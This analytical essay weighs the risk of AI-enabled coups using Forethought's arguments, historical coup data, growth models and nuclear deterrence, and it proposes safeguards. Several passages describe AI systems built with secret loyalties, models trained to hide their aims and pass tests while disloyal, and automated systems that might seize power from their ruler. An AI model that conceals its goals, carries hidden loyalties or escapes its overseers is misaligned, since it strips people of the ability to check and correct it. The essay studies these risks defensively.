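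It is uncertain whether anyone will be far enough ahead. Forethought expects rising costs and faster AI progress to leave fewer leading projects, which will keep their most powerful systems to themselves. Plotters would also need an advantage in the systems that matter during the coup, such as drones, and the company with the best AI researcher may not have the most of those.

The reply that defenders will also have AI is much weaker when the attacker is a president. In a self-coup, the attacker controls the state's AI systems, while the judges and legislators defending against it may have none. Forethought therefore recommends that legislatures build their own technical expertise and that developers share advanced capabilities with several independent institutions.

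### Armies may automate slowly, or buy from several suppliers

Forethought agrees that armies will be cautious about autonomous weapons, but expects competition between states to overcome their caution, especially in a crisis. Slow automation would keep m small and hold down both the attempt rate and the success share. But this would only postpone the danger, and it might not do so for long, because a small force can win if everyone else hesitates.

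Forethought warns that a new ruler could later replace even his closest supporters with AI, which gives a plotter's human allies a reason to be wary. This might deter them from joining, because in Capozza's model a junta that people fear enough is not worth joining. If supporters expected their leader to discard them, b would fall, and so would the attempt rate and the chance of success. This protection would disappear once the plotter no longer needed human allies.

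Buying military AI from several suppliers would reduce the share of the force that any one developer or hacker could control. Forethought recommends this, along with a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The closest historical evidence concerns presidential guards. In data on coups from 1950 to 2017, *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) found that plotters were more likely to succeed if they captured the leader, and less likely to capture him if he had a separate guard. Dividing armed force can therefore lower the share of coup attempts that succeed. It should also discourage attempts, although studies of separate forces have produced conflicting results on this.

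Using several suppliers offers little protection if their products share the same weakness. Forethought worries that one project could become so advanced that it supplies most of the AI used to develop military systems and is also the only one able to check those systems for secret loyalties. A president with authority over every supplier's machines would not need to defeat them separately, so limits on how much one person may command matter more against a self-coup than the number of suppliers.

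### AI systems could refuse

Human reluctance to follow illegal orders has been one of the main checks on power, and developers could try to build the same reluctance into AI. Forethought recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups into their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave. The rules would also require systems used for AI research to refuse to insert secret loyalties. If refusal were reliable, it would lower the success share, and if plotters knew it was reliable, it would lower the attempt rate even more. AI could then be a stronger safeguard than soldiers, since a plotter could not bribe it or threaten its family.

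It is hard to decide when an AI system should refuse an order. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may give contradictory orders and each insist that theirs are legal. According to Forethought, armies have so far used AI that follows instructions and let human operators judge whether an order is legal. Commanders may not trust a machine to overrule them. They could also use AI to draft a legal justification that gets the system to comply.

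It may also not be enough for machines to refuse to take part in a coup, because standing aside in a dispute can help whoever moves first, as Davidson's example of the 90 percent shows. To protect a government as well as loyal soldiers do, some machines would have to defend it, which requires even more trust in their judgement about which government is legitimate.

A plotter inside an AI company might also have a version of the model without these rules. Forethought notes that employees of AI companies already have access to versions with few safeguards. Stix and colleagues propose that companies restrict who may use their most advanced internal systems, and that a dedicated team and an oversight board supervise their use. These measures would mainly lower the attempt rate, because fewer people would be in a position to try.

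The limited evidence on whether AI systems would refuse to help with a coup is mixed. Developers can train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have trained models to conceal their aims until they can act on them. A system that passes a test may therefore still be disloyal. No one has yet seen how a military AI system responds to a commander's order to surround a parliament.

### Courts, officials and the public still have to comply

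A plotter who controls the streets still needs people to collect taxes, run hospitals and obey decrees. Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that eventually returned power to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied with its rule. Singh thinks civilians hardly matter while a coup is under way, unless they can influence officers. Orbach disagrees, citing the crowds that surrounded tanks in Turkey in 2016 and the opposition parties that condemned the coup.

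If Singh is right that civilians have mattered mainly by influencing officers, they would lose that influence once machines replaced soldiers and officers no longer controlled the force. A crowd can shame a conscript or make him hesitate, but it could not sway a drone this way. Forethought adds that AI workers could replace strikers, so a general strike might not work either.

How much AI would weaken public resistance to a coup depends on which jobs it replaces first. If AI replaces soldiers long before most other workers, a plotter could seize the capital but would still depend on millions of people who might refuse to work for him. If it replaces workers in companies and government offices first, the public would lose much of its bargaining power before any coup began.

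Public refusal to cooperate might have little effect on the recorded share of coup attempts that succeed. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so it still counts if a general strike brings down the junta after two weeks. But the prospect of such a strike could keep plotters from trying, which would lower the attempt rate.

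## What annual coup counts leave out: timing, permanence and reach

Even an exact estimate of how much AI would raise the yearly rate of successful coups would leave out when the risk is highest, how long the winner rules, and whether the winner's power extends beyond the country. These omissions hardly mattered for most past coups, because the risk changed slowly, few winners lasted long, and the states they took were usually weak. Forethought's argument that AI-enabled coups would differ from past ones relies on timing, permanence and reach.

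### The same risk in two years instead of ten

Forethought expects that once AI can do AI research, progress could be so fast that AI surpasses humans at weapons design, hacking and political strategy at about the same time. AI companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them, and at that pace a lead of months could be an enormous advantage. Forethought thinks one project's AI could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

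Legislatures and courts would not speed up to match. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a twentieth century that runs at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

If Davidson's 10 percent risk for the United States all falls within ten years and is spread evenly, it comes to 1.05 percent a year. The risk would be less even if one group pulled far ahead only in years six and seven. If the other eight years stayed at the old-democracy rate of 0.046 percent a year, the risk in years six and seven would have to be 5.0 percent each to reach the same total.

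| Chance of a successful coup | Even risk | Risk mostly in years six and seven |
|---|---|---|
| In year one | 1.05% | 0.05% |
| Within five years | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Within seven years | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| Within ten years | 10% | 10% |
| In years eight to ten, if none before | 3.1% | 0.1% |

Two forecasters who agree on the ten-year figure can therefore disagree about next year's risk by a factor of more than 20. Five quiet years would barely help show who was right, because both patterns make five quiet years very likely. Someone who began by thinking the two patterns equally likely would afterwards put the chance of the concentrated one at 51 percent.

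Timing matters even more for safeguards. Suppose a rule requiring several officials to approve orders to military AI halves the yearly risk once it takes effect.

| Rule takes effect at the start of | Ten-year risk, even | Ten-year risk, concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Year six | 7.6% | 5.2% |
| Year seven | 8.1% | 7.6% |
| Year eight | 8.6% | 9.9% |

If the risk is spread evenly over the years, each year of delay adds about half a percentage point of risk. If it is concentrated in a few years, the first five years of delay add almost nothing, the sixth adds 2.4 points, and a rule that arrives in year eight does almost no good. Nobody will know beforehand which years are dangerous, so it is safer to adopt rules early. Forethought wants safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, and worries that AI will gain that ability before good rules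 can be written. It also thinks agreement is easier now, while powerful people do not know which of them would be in a position to seize power. But Forethought says it is very unsure which rules would work, and rules written years ahead may not fit the technology.

The dangerous period may also be long. Forethought says that a government that centralised AI development could hold its lead for many years. At 5 percent a year, the cumulative risk is 10 percent over two years and 79 percent over thirty. Concentrating the risk therefore does not by itself raise or lower the total, which depends on how high the yearly risk climbs and how long it stays there. Past coup rates do not show how high or how long that would be.

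### When several countries depend on the same AI

The formula for combining countries' risks assumes that they are independent. Coup risks have never been fully independent, and shared AI systems could make them much less so. Forethought warns that if AI from a single project designs most military systems in a hurry, it may reuse the same software, so a few flaws would be enough to compromise most of them. Allied armies that bought those systems would share the flaws, along with any secret loyalty the developer had built in.

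If ten countries each have a 5 percent risk of a coup over some period, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one coup is 40 percent and the chance of coups in all ten is practically zero. Suppose instead that a fifth of each country's risk comes from a shared flaw that would cause coups in all ten together. The chance of at least one coup drops to 34 percent, but the chance of coups in all ten rises to 1 percent. The expected number of coups hardly changes. A forecast of the chance of at least one coup would make the second case look slightly safer, although most people would find it far more frightening.

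Correcting for dependence between countries' risks makes little difference for the United States and China. They are unlikely to buy military AI from each other, and most of their combined risk comes from China. If their risks are independent, the ten-year chance of a coup in at least one of them is 2.4 percent. If every American coup coincided with a Chinese one, that chance would fall only to 2.0 percent. Dependence matters more for the many countries that will import their AI from one of the two.

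### How long coup-makers have lasted

Powell and Thyne count a coup that lasts seven days and one that lasts forty years as one success each. In a University of Essex thesis on coups and self-coups, Zhu finds that leaders brought to power by a coup stayed about 6.6 years on average, while incumbents who illegally extended their own rule stayed about 9.4 years beyond the date their lawful term should have ended.

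| Still in power after | Leaders installed by a coup | Leaders who illegally extended their rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 154 | 60 |
| 5 years | 61 (40%) | 41 (68%) |
| 10 years | 32 (21%) | 19 (32%) |
| 20 years | 14 (9%) | 9 (15%) |
| 30 years | 3 (2%) | 2 (3%) |

Zhu leaves out rulers who lasted less than 180 days, so the average for all coups that pass the seven-day test must be lower. But rulers still in office when the data end drop out of the count early, which makes the later percentages slightly too low.

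The gap between the two groups is probably not due to how they took power. Once Zhu allows for economic and political conditions that change during a leader's time in office, the difference is no longer statistically significant. The type of regime matters more, with leaders of military regimes about three times as likely to be ousted as leaders of dominant-party regimes. A ruler's survival thus seems to depend on the organisation that supports him, and AI might replace that organisation.

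Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, followed 773 people who took control of non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016 and held power for at least a week. Of these, 270 lost power against their will, and another 53 died in office of natural causes. The right-hand column below extends Forethought's argument to each way of losing power.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | What obedient AI might change |
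|---|---|---|
| Coup that kept the regime | 83 | Few human insiders left to plot |
| Coup that replaced the regime | 66 | Few human soldiers left to recruit |
| Popular protest | 31 | Crowds could not win over the troops |
| Rebellion | 28 | The state would be better armed, unless the rebels had AI too |
| Foreign overthrow | 24 | Depends on which country is stronger |
| Assassination | 19 | Better protection, but still one mortal person |
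| Impeachment and similar legal removal | 19 | Courts would have nobody to enforce their rulings |
| Natural death | 53 | AI could go on carrying out the dead ruler's wishes |

Coups account for 149 of the 270 forced removals, or 55 percent. All of them depended on people close to power turning against the ruler, and in 83 of them the regime outlasted its leader. Rulers normally cannot remove the threat from these people, because they need them to govern. A ruler with loyal AI might not need them, and Forethought argues that he could then stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems pursue his goals far into the future.

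The leader of an AI-enabled coup could outlast every coup-maker in Zhu's data without perfect security. An average stay of 6.6 years in power corresponds to roughly a 15 percent chance of leaving office each year. If AI cut that chance to a tenth, the average would be 66 years, which is longer than most rulers have left to live. The claim that AI could keep a regime in power indefinitely is much stronger. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse from all causes below 0.07 percent. Old democracies have broken down at about that rate, but only over a few decades of observation.

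There are good reasons to doubt that a ruler could make his rule permanent. Until machines can maintain and improve themselves, some engineers must be able to change the software, and they would be as dangerous to him as a palace guard is now. If he automates their work, he has to trust systems that nobody else can check, and those systems might eventually take power from him, perhaps permanently. After his death, an AI system could still follow his instructions, but it would have to interpret them in situations he never imagined, and his heirs might fight over who gives it new orders.

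Sudduth and Bell also found that leaders who overthrew a whole regime by force were three to five times less likely to be forced out than those who came to power through an irregular reshuffle, presumably because victory had shown rivals how strong they were. But this advantage faded as their original supporters drifted away or were purged, and it did not protect them from insiders or assassins. Software would not drift away as human supporters can, but it is unknown whether each new version would stay as loyal as the last.

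The permanence argument is therefore plausible for a ruler's lifetime and speculative beyond it. If it is right, coup datasets would count the worst possible outcome, a permanent takeover, as one successful coup, and each later year without a coup would lower the country's coup rate.

### From one state to the rest of the world

No coup since 1950 has given its leaders control over most of the world. Forethought thinks a coup in the country that leads in AI could eventually do so, because very rapid progress might make that country far stronger than all others. Napoleon's coup in 1799 is a partial precedent. He took power in one of the strongest states of his time and went on to dominate most of continental Europe, but this took years of war, and a coalition of rivals finally defeated him.

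Besides a successful coup, the claim requires the country to keep its lead through the upheaval, turn that lead into dominance, and overcome any rivals who try to stop it. Its new rulers must also want to dominate other countries.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how dominance could come about through economic growth alone. When all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. The post instead assumes that advanced AI lets an economy turn its output into more labour, so that larger economies grow faster. In its simplest version, an economy that starts at size Y₀ has grown after time t to

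Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k is a constant. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and everyone else together has 40. By the time the leader's output has grown fourfold, to 240, the others have only doubled theirs, to 80, and the leader's share has risen to 75 percent. When the leader has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 percent. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can hold only for a while, and the post notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

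The post then adds conditions as it works through objections:

- The leading country needs more than half of world output, since the others could otherwise trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. The post estimates that its share could reach about 70 percent if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain.
- It must accept a temporary loss from reducing trade, because no country makes everything it needs.
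- It must stop other countries from copying its technology.
- It must be united enough to do this against the interests of its own companies.

The post presents copying as the most convincing objection. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, AI would direct workers in German factories, and much of the new machinery would end up outside the United States. Blocking those sales would make the country poorer in the short run and offend many of its citizens. After a coup, a small group that ran the government and the economy through obedient AI could forbid the sales and ignore the complaints. But a coup might also drive away allies whose factories and chipmaking equipment the country still needed, and the post does not estimate how much harm that would do.

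*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), uses a more detailed model and reaches a less definite conclusion. It simulates a leading and a lagging economy thousands of times, with head starts of 3 to 24 months. In some simulations, the laggard copies the technology and the lead fades. In others, even a modest lead keeps growing, because AI improves itself or because using AI widely brings in data and money for further investment. The laggard does best if it responds while the gap is still small. The model assumes that AI works reliably and can fully replace human labour, and many of the other inputs are guesses, so the simulations show that lasting dominance is possible but not that it is likely.

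### Rival powers and nuclear deterrence

Forethought's post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* deliberately leaves out military intervention. One commenter on the forum LessWrong thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest, but only if it has a sizeable head start and nobody attacks it or imposes an effective blockade. Those are large exceptions, because other governments would have strong reasons to sabotage data centres or cut off supplies if they saw a new dictator's economy outgrowing theirs.

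Nuclear weapons are a more lasting obstacle. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a key check on what even technologically very powerful states can impose on others. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. His co-author Nikita Lalwani explained in the same interview that one way to defeat deterrence would be a "splendid first strike" that destroys a rival's whole arsenal, including submarines and mobile launchers built to be hard to find.

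AI might help find submerged missile submarines. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that systems which reliably located them could weaken a state's confidence that it could retaliate. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and producing military hardware by a factor of ten, which would make disarming strikes realistic for a country with a lead in AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that rivals have so far had time to protect their arsenals because military technology advanced slowly.

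However, the standard for success is extremely high. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says a decisive advantage would require disabling all other states' arsenals at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return. A single surviving submarine can destroy many cities. The attacker could not rehearse the strike and would have to trust its AI's estimate that nothing had been missed. A ruler who had just won control of a rich country would risk losing all of it by attempting such a strike.

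Nuclear deterrence still leaves two gaps. It works much less well against a country that outgrows its rivals than against one that attacks them, since hardly any government would start a nuclear war because a rival's economy was growing too fast. It also protects only the nine nuclear powers and the allies they are willing to defend. If the coup took place in the United States, the countries that rely on American protection would depend on the new ruler for it. He would also inherit the American arsenal, which would deter anyone outside the country from removing him. Nuclear weapons therefore make worldwide control less likely, but they make control of the captured state more secure.

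### Why a low probability does not settle the matter

Timing is part of estimating how likely a coup is, while permanence and reach mainly affect how much harm it would do. They also affect the likelihood somewhat, because power that would last tempts more people to try to seize it. If a plotter would lose as much by failing as he would gain by succeeding, he needs a 50 percent chance of success to break even. Tripling the gain lowers that to 25 percent.

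A rough calculation shows how poor a guide probability can be to harm. It measures harm in person-years, the number of people under the ruler multiplied by the years he rules. The first three rows use coup rates from before advanced AI. The last row assumes that one in ten coups in the United States leads to control of the whole world. The population of the average country and the fifty-year reign are also assumptions.

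| Case | Yearly chance | People ruled | Years ruled | Expected person-years, per year of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average country | 0.9% | 20 million | 6.6 | 1.2 million |
| United States, ordinary duration | 0.046% | 340 million | 6.6 | 1.0 million |
| United States, lasting rule | 0.046% | 340 million | 50 | 7.8 million |
| Whole world, lasting rule | 0.0046% | 8 billion | 50 | 18 million |

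A coup in the United States is about 20 times less likely than one in the average country, but the larger population alone almost offsets that difference in expected harm. If the resulting rule also lasts longer, the expected harm is more than six times as large as in the average country. Worldwide rule makes it larger still, even though it has the lowest probability in the table. Ranking the four cases by probability alone would almost reverse their order.

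Person-years are a crude measure because they count a year under a mild junta the same as a year under a murderous one. They also leave out the chance to correct a mistake, which people lose if a ruler can never be removed. Including either severity or this loss could make the lasting cases look worse.

The table can also overstate the expected harm. The last row depends on the guess that one coup in ten would spread to the whole world. If the true figure were one in a thousand, the expected harm would fall to about 0.18 million person-years, the lowest in the table. However large the stakes, estimating the expected harm requires a probability for each step between seizing a capital and controlling the world, and coup datasets contain no cases on which to base those probabilities.
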